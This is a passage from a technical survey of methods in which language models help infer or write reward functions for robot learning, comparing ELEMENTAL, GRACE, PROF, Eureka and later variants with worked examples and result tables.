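The weight on speed went up, even though the policy was already faster than the demonstrator. The third line lowered both weights, but the fourth line keeps their overall size fixed, so an update can change only the balance between features. If the gaps had been −3 and −3, the weights would have returned to (0.5, 0.5).

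Normalising the gradient prevents large feature values from causing huge jumps in the weights. It also makes the step the same length whether the gaps are (−2, −4) or (−0.02, −0.04), so the updates don't shrink as the match improves. Chen and colleagues used a step size of 1.0, which in this example gives (0.17, −0.17) and then (0.5, −0.5). A single update would switch the reward from encouraging bounce to penalising it. With steps that large and only five updates, the final weights probably depend quite a lot on where the last step landed.

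Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why updates of this general kind work. They start from the problem of finding the most random policy whose feature totals match the demonstrations, and turn the matching requirement into a set of prices:

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(policy totals − demonstration totals)

H(π) measures how random the policy π's choices are, and θ holds one reward weight per feature. For fixed weights, the best policy maximizes expected reward plus H(π). The learner then lowers the weight of any feature that this policy produces more of than the demonstrations do. In Gleave and Toyer's procedure, the learner finds the best policy exactly before each small change of weights. ELEMENTAL trains the policy only part of the way, which takes much less computation but loses the guarantee of reaching the same answer.

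The weight normalisation is a second departure. In the maximum-entropy model, the size of the weights determines how consistently the expert picks the better path. In the coffee example, weights of −1 on goal distance and −1.8 on the laptop made the model take the detour nine times in ten. Scaling them down to −0.36 and −0.64 reduces that to about seven times in ten. Chen and colleagues justify the normalisation on the grounds that scaling a reward doesn't change its meaning, which is true for a policy that simply maximises reward but not for the maximum-entropy model.

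### What a gap that persists tells the model

After the five updates, the model receives a prompt with the feature averages for the policy and the demonstrations, the fitted weights, the average length of an attempt, and instructions for interpreting them. If the two averages for a feature differ a lot, IRL could not match the feature as written, and the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it, and checking for bugs such as reading the wrong entry of the state. A feature with a weight near zero may be unimportant, and short attempts suggest that the policy is failing. The model may also add features. The process runs for three rounds, usually with three versions of the feature function in each.

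In the earlier example of the coffee-carrying arm, the only feature is distance to the goal, which totals 10.5 for the policy and 11.4 for the demonstrations. Ordinary IRL closed this gap by raising the weight from −1 to about +2.2, which rewarded staying away from the goal. With ELEMENTAL's update and a step size of 0.3, the weight rises to −0.7 and normalisation returns it to −1, so the gap remains and appears in the model's next prompt. The restriction on the weights is useful here because it keeps IRL from compensating for the missing feature with an absurd reward. But the totals show only that the person stays farther from the goal than the policy does. The model has to infer from the picture or the task description that the laptop is the reason.

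A gap between the learned policy's feature totals and the demonstrator's doesn't prove that the features are wrong. The demonstrator's own policy has the demonstrator's totals on any set of features, so exact IRL with weights of unlimited size could in principle get arbitrarily close to a match, apart from sampling noise in the demonstrations. In practice, a gap can also come from too little training or from limits on the weights, and then rewriting a good feature may not help. A policy can also match every listed total and still miss something that isn't on the list.

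### Two rounds with a simulated humanoid

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible. GPT-4o first proposed forward speed divided by ten, uprightness, and how well the robot faces its target. These are the numbers from the first two rounds:

| Round | Feature | Demonstrations | Policy | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward speed ÷ 10 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
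| 1 | Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.107 |
| 1 | Heading | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.201 |
| 2 | Forward speed | 5.67 | 5.04 | 0.549 |
| 2 | Uprightness, rescaled | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.253 |
| 2 | Heading, rescaled | 0.83 | 0.92 | −0.079 |
| 2 | Sideways speed | 2.31 | 2.05 | 0.119 |

In the first round, the reward penalised the robot for being upright, even though its attempts lasted only 691 steps on average, against 1,000 for the demonstrations, presumably because it kept falling over. The likely explanation is that the table contains averages per step, whereas the method's equations use totals per trajectory. A robot that falls early can still have a high average uprightness per step. Multiplying the averages by the trajectory lengths gives a total uprightness of about 685 for the policy and 940 for the demonstrations, so an update based on totals would have raised the weight on uprightness.

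GPT-4o responded by making the speed feature ten times larger, stretching the other two, and adding the absolute sideways speed. Multiplying a feature by ten changes nothing in exact IRL, because its weight can shrink by the same factor, but it gives the feature more influence when the weights are normalised. In the second round, speed contributed about 2.8 to the reward of an average step and uprightness about 0.16, although their weights were 0.55 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues treat the weights as a guide to each feature's importance, but that works only if the features have similar scales.

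GPT-4o's stated reason for adding sideways speed as a feature was "to penalize sideways movement". However, the demonstrator moved sideways more than the policy did, so IRL gave the feature a positive weight, and the reward increases with sideways movement. The language model proposes features and the demonstrations set their weights so that the demonstrations can override the model's guesses, as they did here. It's unclear whether the positive weight is right. Swaying may simply be a side effect of running fast, in which case sideways speed is a spurious feature. Hwang and colleagues designed their masks to prevent this kind of mistake, but ELEMENTAL has no similar protection.

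The second reward worked better. The robot's speed rose from about 4.0 to 5.0, compared with the demonstrator's 5.7, and its attempts lasted 932 steps. But it now leaned more than the demonstrator, so the revision had overcorrected its uprightness.

### Removing parts of the method

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine tasks in IsaacGym, a robot simulator, with five demonstrations per task. The tasks range from balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) to handling objects with a robotic hand. They also tested six versions of ELEMENTAL, each with one part removed or changed. In the text version, the model receives ten states from a demonstration as lists of numbers instead of a picture. In the random-image version, it receives a picture of unrelated behaviour, such as a humanoid falling over, while IRL still uses the good demonstrations.

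Each cell gives the task return, averaged over the last 100 steps of training, for the best of three runs. Higher is better, but the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Full method | No reflection | No gradient normalisation | No weight normalisation | No images | Text | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 233.92 | 114.66 | 186.52 | 192.51 | 178.68 | 207.51 | 269.46 |
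| Ball balance | 464.40 | 153.52 | 423.78 | 459.33 | 304.58 | 412.17 | 352.53 |
| Quadcopter | −0.30 | −0.93 | −1.20 | −0.54 | −1.01 | −0.92 | −1.07 |
| Cabinet | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Ant | 8.49 | 5.05 | 7.29 | 3.23 | 8.16 | 7.43 | 7.13 |
| Humanoid | 4.70 | 3.65 | 2.73 | 4.87 | 4.49 | 4.60 | 3.93 |
| Anymal | −0.83 | −1.71 | −0.95 | −1.15 | −1.41 | −0.88 | −1.07 |
| Allegro hand | 22.97 | 0.02 | 13.39 | 0.04 | 18.52 | 7.07 | 20.75 |
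| Shadow hand | 2.71 | 0.03 | 2.32 | 1.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.33 |

Removing the reflection step lowered the score on every task, to nearly zero on the cabinet and the two hands. This is the strongest evidence for revising features, but some of the improvement may come from having more attempts, since the full method gets three rounds of feature functions and the version without reflection apparently gets one. Sampling the same number of functions without feedback would have separated the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts.

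The normalisation steps also seem to matter, although they are awkward in theory. Every score fell without gradient normalisation. Removing weight normalisation lowered eight scores, including the Allegro hand's, which dropped from 22.97 to 0.04, and slightly raised the humanoid's.

The evidence for images is weaker. The full method beat the version without images on all nine tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model extracts useful information from the images. But random images also beat no images on six of the nine tasks. On the Shadow hand, the score was 0.03 without images, 2.33 with random images and 2.71 with the correct ones. A random image still shows the robot and its surroundings, which might help a little, but it can't show the model how to do the task. Much of the apparent benefit on the Shadow hand must therefore have another cause, possibly chance variation in the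 code the model wrote.

On Cartpole, random images even scored higher than the right ones, 269 to 234, but this is probably noise. When Chen and colleagues ran the full method with five seeds, its Cartpole score averaged 258.5 with a standard deviation of 42.7, and the best run reached 309. With that much variation, the drop from 234 to 208 with text could also be noise. The cabinet score is also unreliable, since the five-seed average was 0.18, half the best-of-three figure. The humanoid's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so its fall to 3.93 with random images is more convincing.

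Images may help most on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o's training data extends past the release of IsaacGym, so it may include the standard reward code. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported three-seed averages for the Ant, a four-legged robot. On the standard task, the method averaged 6.80 with images and 7.03 without. It averaged 4.35 with images and 2.57 without when gravity was roughly halved, and 7.41 with images and 6.02 without when the Ant had to run backward. Three seeds are too few to settle this, but the pattern would be expected if GPT-4o had already learned a good reward for the standard task.

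Replacing pictures with text lowered the score on all nine tasks. Chen and colleagues present this as a comparison with ALGAE's way of showing demonstrations, but it doesn't test ALGAE itself, because the model was not given a contrasting robot trajectory or required to name a missing feature.

IRL on the raw state, with no features from a language model, scored 28 on Cartpole and 0.88 on the Ant, far below the full method, so the proposed features were very useful to IRL. Chen and colleagues also gave the features to behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly, and it failed on most tasks. This second comparison is less informative because the cloned policy received only the features, and three or four numbers are not enough to choose a humanoid's joint movements. In ELEMENTAL the policy receives the whole state, and only the reward depends on the features.

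Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a stronger language model, made little difference. The average score was higher with o1 on four tasks, lower on four and equal on one, though some of those averages come from very few runs. The correlation between the fitted rewards and the ground-truth reward varied widely across tasks, averaging 0.93 on the Anymal, another four-legged robot, but only 0.32 on the quadcopter and 0.27 on the Shadow hand.

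### Demonstrations from policies and from people

All the simulated demonstrations came from policies that had already learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. This makes the test easier than the intended use. The demonstrator has the same body as the learner and moves consistently, so the learner can reproduce its behaviour. Training the demonstrator also required a working reward, which is what ELEMENTAL is supposed to supply.

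Reporting the best of three runs adds to the problem, because picking the best run requires the task's own score, which a user who has only demonstrations wouldn't have. The experts who chose the frames for the arm tasks also helped the model, because a frame of the hand touching the cabinet handle is a strong hint that the distance to the handle matters.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ELEMENTAL needs reasonably good demonstrations, and cite the random-image results as evidence. But those results only show the effect of misleading the VLM. In simulation, they did not test poor demonstrations in the weight-fitting step, where the damage could be greater. The update adjusts the weights to match the demonstrator's totals even when the demonstrator performs poorly, so in the worked example it counted the policy's extra speed as an error.

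A study with a real robot addresses some of these objections. Twelve people taught a robot arm three salad-mixing skills: reaching a mushroom, moving to the bowl, and stirring with a spoon. They guided the arm by hand and described what they wanted in words. Software selected ten evenly spaced camera frames, so no expert had to choose them, and each round of learning took under four minutes. Participants rated the result well above that of Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the whole reward from text. One participant had demonstrated a position slightly to the left of the bowl and found that feedback corrected it.

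The study shows that ordinary demonstrations can be good enough for short arm movements. Participants watched the robot after each round and told it what to change, so the study doesn't show that comparing feature totals is enough to correct the features. In the simulations, the model had only those totals.

### Asking a person about the mismatch

When the fit is poor, other methods ask the person for more input: Bobu and colleagues ask for a new feature, and Merker and colleagues ask for new demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, in which the person watches the robot and corrects it in words. FLEX uses demonstrations only to fit the weights.

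A person can name the right feature directly in a sentence, which they can't do with a trajectory. For example, when the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model first adds a feature for distance to the laptop if nothing on the list covers it. It then broadens the feature to all electronics, and finally removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

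In simple grid worlds, FLEX scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on each of seven kinds of mismatch. A version of ALGAE that received the same corrections scored 1.00 when the reward only lacked a feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow and 0.69 when the reward needed all three kinds of edit. FLEX's lead is expected, because the experimenters built these scenarios around its three operations. A version that asked the model to rewrite the whole feature list in one answer scored between 0.64 and 0.99, and did worst on the simplest case, adding one feature. ELEMENTAL's reflection step also asks for a complete rewrite, so it may be similarly unreliable from one attempt to the next.

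The experimenters then gave a simulated arm five successive corrections, changing the objects on the table each time. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The ALGAE version got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because it retained every irrelevant feature it had added. ELEMENTAL can drop features, which should help, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on one fixed task at a time.

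FLEX ignores information about amounts. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature and does not change that feature's weight. A demonstration with a wider detour would lower the weight further.

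## Searching for reward programs that tell expert behaviour from other behaviour

In ELEMENTAL, a language model writes the features and an IRL update sets their weights. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes the whole reward as a Python program, including its constants. *GRACE* uses the demonstrations to select which programs to keep.

A program can express rewards that are awkward to write as a weighted sum, such as a bonus for opening the second door only if the first is already open. But the usual IRL update doesn't apply, because a program can't be differentiated with respect to its text. GRACE (Generating Rewards As CodE) uses evolutionary search instead. It keeps a population of candidate programs, makes altered copies of the better ones, and discards the worst.

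Before language models could write such programs, Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, had an engineer write a program that listed the events that matter in a task but left the size of each reward blank. In one of their grid tasks, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the reward for picking up the key is larger than the penalty for dropping it, the agent can collect reward indefinitely by repeating the two actions. Zhou and Li searched for reward values that would produce trajectories a neural network couldn't tell from the demonstrations. On this task, a single demonstration was enough. GRACE also tests rewards by telling trajectories apart, but its language model writes both the program and the reward values.

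### One round of the search

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in three settings, including BabyAI, a grid world where an agent gets an instruction such as "go to the red ball". The state is a grid in which each cell holds numeric codes for the type of object, its colour, and details such as which way the agent faces.

The search starts with trajectories from an expert and from an agent that moves at random. GPT-4o reads some of the expert's trajectories and writes the first programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number. GRACE then scores every program on how well it separates expert states from the others.

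GRACE picks parent programs for the next generation, favouring those with better scores. The prompt contains the parent's code, a sample of states that it scored wrongly, and the reward it gave each one. The language model explains what to correct and writes a new version. In one published example, an early program had the wrong number for yellow and did not recognise boxes. The model had corrected both errors by the tenth iteration. GRACE keeps the best programs from the old and new generations and repeats the process, with a population of 20 and up to 100 generations.

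Sapora and colleagues say that GRACE needs no description of the task, but it does get some information about the goal. The program receives the text of the instruction, so the search only has to find what "go to the red ball" means on the grid. BabyAI episodes also end when the agent succeeds, and Sapora and colleagues count only the last state of each expert trajectory as an expert state, so the successful states are already labelled. A demonstration of carrying coffee past a laptop has no such label, because the path matters rather than the final state.

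### How the demonstrations score a program

The score comes from adversarial IRL (AIRL), a method that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for neural networks. It turns the reward r(s) into a probability that state s came from the expert:

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy would take the action a taken in that state. D is above one half when r(s) is greater than log π(a|s), so an action that the policy takes often needs a higher reward to count as the expert's. The program's score is

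f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

where the negative states are all those that the program should score low.

Suppose the policy chooses among four moves at random, so π is 0.25. A program gives a reward of 1 to an expert state and −3 to a negative state. For the expert state, D = 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.25) = 0.92, and for the negative state, D = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 0.17. The score f is log 0.92 + log(1 − 0.17), or about −0.27. A program that gave both states a reward of 1 would score about −2.6. GRACE picks parents in proportion to exp(f), so the first program would be about ten times as likely to be picked.

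This score can never exceed zero, yet the published "fitness" results reach 1.0. They use a simpler measure, where 1.0 means that every expert state gets a higher reward than every negative state. A program that gives a reward of 100 for success and 0 otherwise ranks the states perfectly, but with π at 0.25 the formula scores it at only about −1.6, because a reward of 0 is still above log 0.25. The published BabyAI program looks much like this, so it's unclear how closely the search followed the formula.

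### Using the trained policy's mistakes

Random trajectories are easy to tell from an expert's. In the coffee task, an arm that moves at random rarely brings the cup near the goal, so a program that rewards only being near the goal would separate the two sets well. The search would therefore have no evidence from the data that the laptop matters.

GRACE's third step is to train a policy on the best program and add its rollouts to the negative examples. A policy trained to get near the goal carries the cup straight over the laptop. The program gives those states high rewards, but they are now negative examples, so the next prompt shows them to the model as errors. A program that also penalises being close to the laptop separates the enlarged data better. Reinforcement learning exposes such loopholes because it searches for behaviour the program rewards highly, while a random agent would find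 them only by luck.

The drawback of this step is that it puts everything the policy does on the negative list. The straight path and the detour share their first and last states, so those states now appear on both lists. The overlap grows as the policy improves. If the policy behaved exactly like the expert, the two lists would be indistinguishable, and the best possible program would have D equal to one half everywhere and a score of −1.39. GRACE revises the program only if it scores badly on the new rollouts, but that happens both when the policy has found a loophole and when it has learned the task, because in both cases the program gives high reward to states on the negative list.

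A trained policy also tends to repeat itself. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes this problem for a related kind of reward, where a policy that exploits the current reward produces trajectories that cluster around one path and omit failures and alternatives. One round may therefore expose only one loophole. GRACE keeps the random trajectories and all earlier rollouts, which should reduce this problem. For text, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) refits its discriminator to the policy's recent outputs.

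Sapora and colleagues used this step only for robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where they ran ten rounds of it. They found it unnecessary in BabyAI and on Android phones, where they evolved the programs on the initial data alone.

Some of the BabyAI failures look like ones this step should catch. For a task that requires opening two doors in order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. For one that requires swapping two balls between rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that treating the policy's own states as negative would easily fix these errors. That seems likely, but they report no BabyAI experiment that tests it.

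### Eight demonstrations against two thousand

On BabyAI's 20 tasks, programs produced from eight expert and eight random trajectories per task ranked the held-out states perfectly. Accuracy was still 0.95 with only one random trajectory, but fell to between 0.46 and 0.61 with only one expert trajectory, which may be little better than guessing.

A more demanding test is to train a policy on the program and measure how often it succeeds. Sapora and colleagues compared this with training on BabyAI's true reward and with GAIL, a method in which a neural network learns to tell the expert from the policy and its output serves as the reward. GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per task. These are some of the success rates:

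| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door by location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Open the door matching the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
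| Sort two balls by room (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Agents trained on GRACE's rewards did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward on 16 of the 20 individual tasks, and never did worse than GAIL. They can outperform agents trained on the true reward because BabyAI rewards only success, while GRACE's programs often reward progress too.

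The comparison with GAIL overstates the advantage of writing code. GRACE's programs read the grid of object codes, whereas the GAIL network had to learn from pictures of the grid. GAIL trained on eight demonstrations had a success rate near zero on most tasks, probably partly because it had to recognise a red ball in an image. A GAIL network that read the same grid would have been a fairer comparison.

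BabyAI is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen its code in training, which is why Sapora and colleagues added the three new tasks. Two of them were so hard that even the true reward produced almost no successes, which makes them poor tests of GRACE. On the third, in which the agent has to open the door whose colour matches a key, GRACE's success rate was less than half that of the true reward.

That failure occurred even though GRACE's programs reached perfect accuracy on every BabyAI task. This may be because a randomly moving agent seldom opens any door, so a program that rewards opening the wrong one could still rank the test states perfectly. Rollouts from a trained policy would show whether this happened.

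### Phones and walking robots

On Android, the expert data were recordings of people setting a timer or using the stopwatch in the Clock app, with 8 to 12 demonstrations per task. The negative trajectories came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar. A program could rank those low by recognising the Clock app, so perfect accuracy is weak evidence that it can detect whether a timer was set. Policies trained on GRACE's rewards did about as well as those trained on the true reward, but average success stayed between roughly 0.68 and 0.72 under both. The policy, a pretrained vision-language model, apparently learned little from either reward.

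The MuJoCo robots are a better test of the full method, since the state is a list of unlabelled numbers and GRACE ran all ten rounds. Sapora and colleagues report these average returns, measured by the true reward:

| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
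| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE came close to the true reward on the Hopper and the Ant. Its Walker results varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 600, so its small differences from the neural methods, GAIL and AIRL, mean little on that robot. On the Humanoid, GRACE was about a tenth below the true reward, while GAIL and AIRL matched it when they had 200 demonstrations. Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small model with public weights, did at least as well as GPT-4o on three of the four robots, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the strongest model.

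A language model can't infer much from long lists of joint angles, so it writes a second function that computes statistics for each number in the state, such as the difference between the expert's average and the policy's. The results go into the next prompt. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the Humanoid's state is too long for the model to reason about even with this help.

GRACE made about 2,000 calls to the model for each MuJoCo reward, which is what 100 generations of 20 programs would need. ALGAE needs only a few calls per missing feature, though it starts from a nearly complete reward. GRACE's calls take little compute compared with training a policy for every candidate, which Eureka has to do because it picks programs by task return. GRACE scores a program just by running it on stored states.

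### When the reward is right but too sparse

A reward program can distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour and still be useless for training. On the two-door task, if the program gives reward only when the second door opens, an untrained policy that never gets that far receives no reward, whatever it does. Policies trained on GRACE's first program for this task got stuck for this reason.

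Learned neural rewards have a similar problem. *EvIL* (Sapora et al., 2024) shows that training a new policy from scratch on a reward recovered by IRL often works badly. In the Ant environment, the new policy ended with a negative return, and the policies for the other three robots stopped improving too early. Adding an evolved shaping term, which gives extra reward meant to guide learning, improved results for all four robots.

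GRACE shapes the reward through another prompt. If a program ranks the stored states well but the policy fails to learn, the model receives complete expert trajectories with the reward at every step and must rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily from the start of the trajectory to the end. On the two-door task, this produced a reward that the agent could learn from quickly. But someone has to notice that the policy has failed, which is hard without a measure of success.

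Shaping can also change which behaviour is best. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) notes that one form of shaping is known to leave the best policy unchanged. It rewards the agent for gains in some measure of progress and penalises it for losses, so going back and forth yields no net reward. GRACE doesn't require this form. Its published BabyAI program gives a reward of 1/(1 + d) at every step, where d is the number of cells to the target, so an agent standing beside a ball and facing the wrong way receives 0.5 per step, or about 50 over a 100-step episode. Facing the ball ends the episode with a reward of 100, so success is still better, but if that reward had been 40, the agent would have done better to keep standing there.

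### Reading the program

Anyone who can read Python can do that sum before training starts, which is the main advantage of code over a neural reward. They can also see how the definition of success changed. An early version of the same BabyAI program gave a reward of 100 if the target was nowhere on the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. The later version gives no reward in that case and requires the target to be in the cell directly in front of the agent.

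The published Android timer reward gives 0.2 for selecting the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits, and 100 for an exact match. According to a comment in the code, an exact match counts even if the timer hasn't started, which may not be what the user wants. The function that parses the instruction looks for numerals and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none, so the program would reward a one-minute timer for the instruction "set a timer for one hour". A person reading the code can find these errors in a few minutes, even though they might never appear in the training data.

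The Hopper program is harder to check. When feature 5 of the state (counting from zero) is positive, the program adds three times its value to the reward. This feature is forward speed in the standard Hopper state, so the search found the most important part of the task from unlabelled data. However, the program doesn't name the feature, so an inspector has to look up what it means.

The program's comments are also wrong in places, so someone who read only the comments would misunderstand the reward. According to the comments, negative values of the first number receive a bonus because the expert's values are usually negative, but the code subtracts reward for negative values. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by only 2, so the program slightly favours positive values, which it was supposed to discourage. The policy did well anyway, perhaps because the reward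 for speed is larger.

The constants in this program are all round numbers such as 0.5, 2 and 3, which suggests that the model guessed them. Chen and colleagues used IRL to set such constants because they expected language models to do it badly. *InterEvolve* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, similarly uses a language model to revise the program's terms and stages, and a numerical optimiser to tune the constants before the next revision. GRACE could probably tune its constants this way too, using the demonstrations to score each setting.

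Reading a program also can't reveal what the program can't measure. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that reward code can be precise and still wrong if the available variables leave out part of the task. If the state doesn't include the laptop's position, no program that reads the state can protect the laptop.

Images cause the opposite problem. The laptop is in the picture, but only as a pattern across thousands of pixels, and nobody knows how to write short, readable rules that recognise it from every angle and in every light. Sapora and colleagues give the example of rewarding a robot for going to a cat. GRACE's programs therefore read object codes in BabyAI and the text description of the screen on Android, even though the model receives pictures of both while writing the code. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the program call a pretrained object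 detector, a neural network that has learned such patterns from examples. The rules would stay readable, but the reward would depend on a network that an inspector can't read.

### Other reward programs learned from demonstrations

Few methods infer a reward program from demonstrations. Triantafyllidis and colleagues review five closely related methods, and only GRACE does this. They count demonstrations as privileged information because a demonstration reveals the task. Their own method has a vision-language model judge rollouts instead. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also uses a language model to guide an evolutionary search, and scores candidates by how well the policy matches an expert. The search evolves a general formula for assigning rewards in imitation learning, so the result doesn't describe any one task.

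In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the structure of a reward without a language model. They recover reward machines, which are small diagrams of the stages of a task, and ask for longer trajectories where the data leave the stages unclear. Their examples are grid worlds.

The closest relative of GRACE is PROF, by Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, which works from recorded data without letting the agent act at all. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and writes five reward programs. PROF tests each one on a single expert trajectory, a set of other recorded trajectories, and 10,000 copies of the expert's trajectory with random noise added. The score, leaving aside a 1% tolerance, is

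S = ½ × (share of recorded trajectories that earn no more than the expert + share of noisy copies that earn less than the expert)

A program that ranks the expert above 90% of the recordings and all of the noisy copies scores 0.95. The model then compares the best program with the worst, explains why the best one scored higher, and writes five improved versions.

On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and running robots, policies trained on PROF's rewards scored 724.8 in total, against 692.4 with the benchmark's own reward. Across six maze tasks, the totals were 409.4 and 378.0. However, Sun and colleagues picked the trajectory with the highest true return as the expert one, which a user without a reward function couldn't do.

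Performance peaked after one round of improvement on the robots and after two on the mazes, then declined. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking. PROF doesn't train a policy until the search is over, so a program that ranks the expert first for the wrong reason can stay at the top.

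## Reward code scored only by task return

Unlike PROF, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) trains a policy on every reward program that runs and keeps the program whose policy earns the highest task return. It needs no demonstrations. Many later systems that use a language model to write reward code build on it.

### One round of Eureka

The language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, receives a short description of the task and the environment's source code with the reward code removed. A script cuts the source code down to the part that computes the state, which shows the model the names of the available variables. GPT-4 then writes a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of each of its terms. It writes 16 of these functions independently, so the method can tolerate bugs in a few of them. On every task, at least one of the first 16 ran.

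Eureka trains one policy with each working reward program, measures each policy's task return, and asks the language model for 16 revisions of the program that scored best. The prompt contains that program and a text summary of its training, but none of the earlier programs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, which produced up to 400 reward programs per task.

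The summary lists the value of every reward term at ten points during training, along with the task return. In one example, a simulated Shadow Hand, a robotic hand with five fingers, has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first program had a single term, whose value rose from 0.03 to 0.31 and then hardly changed, while the task return, which counts successes in a row, rose from 0 to about 9. According to the prompt, if a term stays nearly constant, training can't improve it as written, and the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. GPT-4 kept this term and added a penalty for turning the object too fast. The best task return rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

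ELEMENTAL's prompt gives very similar advice, but it also shows each feature's average value in the demonstrations. Eureka's prompt has no such target. It shows when a term is flat, but not whether training failed or the robot was already doing what the term rewards.

The new penalty doesn't match GPT-4's description of it. It is zero up to a rotation speed of 5, and above that it equals exp(−10(ω − 5)), where ω is the speed. That gives 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so very fast turning gets almost no penalty. The return went up anyway, perhaps by chance, since each program gets only one training run during the search. Selection by task return will keep a faulty term like this one as long as the policy scores well.

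### The 2023 results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from IsaacGym, and the other 20 required two robotic hands to work together. The team compared Eureka's rewards with rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They reported that Eureka's did better on 24 tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52%. A few of the 24 may be ties, because in the detailed results these are tasks where Eureka matched or beat the researchers' rewards.

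The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka had the advantage that it could try hundreds of programs and choose the best one using the same measure later used to evaluate it. An expert's reward may also be designed for other goals. For example, if it includes terms for both smooth movement and speed, its policy may run more slowly by design and lose a comparison based on speed alone.

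Two further tests support the usefulness of the feedback loop. Removing the values of the reward terms from the prompt, leaving only the task return, lowered the average score on the IsaacGym tasks by 28.6%, with larger losses on robots with more joints. Two rounds of 16 programs also beat a single round of 32, so the gain did not come just from more attempts.

Eureka can also start from an expert's reward. In one task, a two-handed robot pours from a kettle into a bucket. The expert's reward combined the distances from the fingers to the two handles with the distance from the spout to the bucket, and the policy trained on it succeeded 11% of the time. GPT-4 kept the same distances but changed their scaling and weights, and success rose to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. Chen and colleagues built ELEMENTAL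 on nearly the reverse view, that language models name features well but weight them badly. Both could be right, because Eureka doesn't need GPT-4 to get the weights right the first time. It can try many settings and choose among them based on training results.

### What has followed

Much of the later work changes how the search allocates its attempts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, criticize Eureka as greedy because it builds only on the latest winner. Their method keeps all past programs in a tree, sometimes returns to a branch that looked weak but has had little testing, and can combine terms from several branches. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, object to the computation needed to fully train a policy on every candidate reward. They train each policy a little, then continue training those whose task return looks promising. This used up to eight times less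 computation, but a reward that produces slow early progress can be passed over if the method settles on another too soon.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) keeps a shared pool of individual reward terms from round to round, rather than whole programs. Each term has a name, a description and its own code, and the reward is a weighted sum of terms from the pool. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite terms. A term's weight depends partly on the model's assessment of it and partly on how closely its value tracked task return during training. If every new version scores clearly below the best so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool.

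This resembles ELEMENTAL's division between proposing features and setting weights, but uses task return instead of demonstrations. The division seems to help, since the average score on three tasks fell to 64% of the full method's when Liu and colleagues let the language model alone set the weights. But a correlation can give credit to a side effect. If a humanoid sways more as it learns to run faster, a term for swaying would gain weight, much as sideways speed did in ELEMENTAL.

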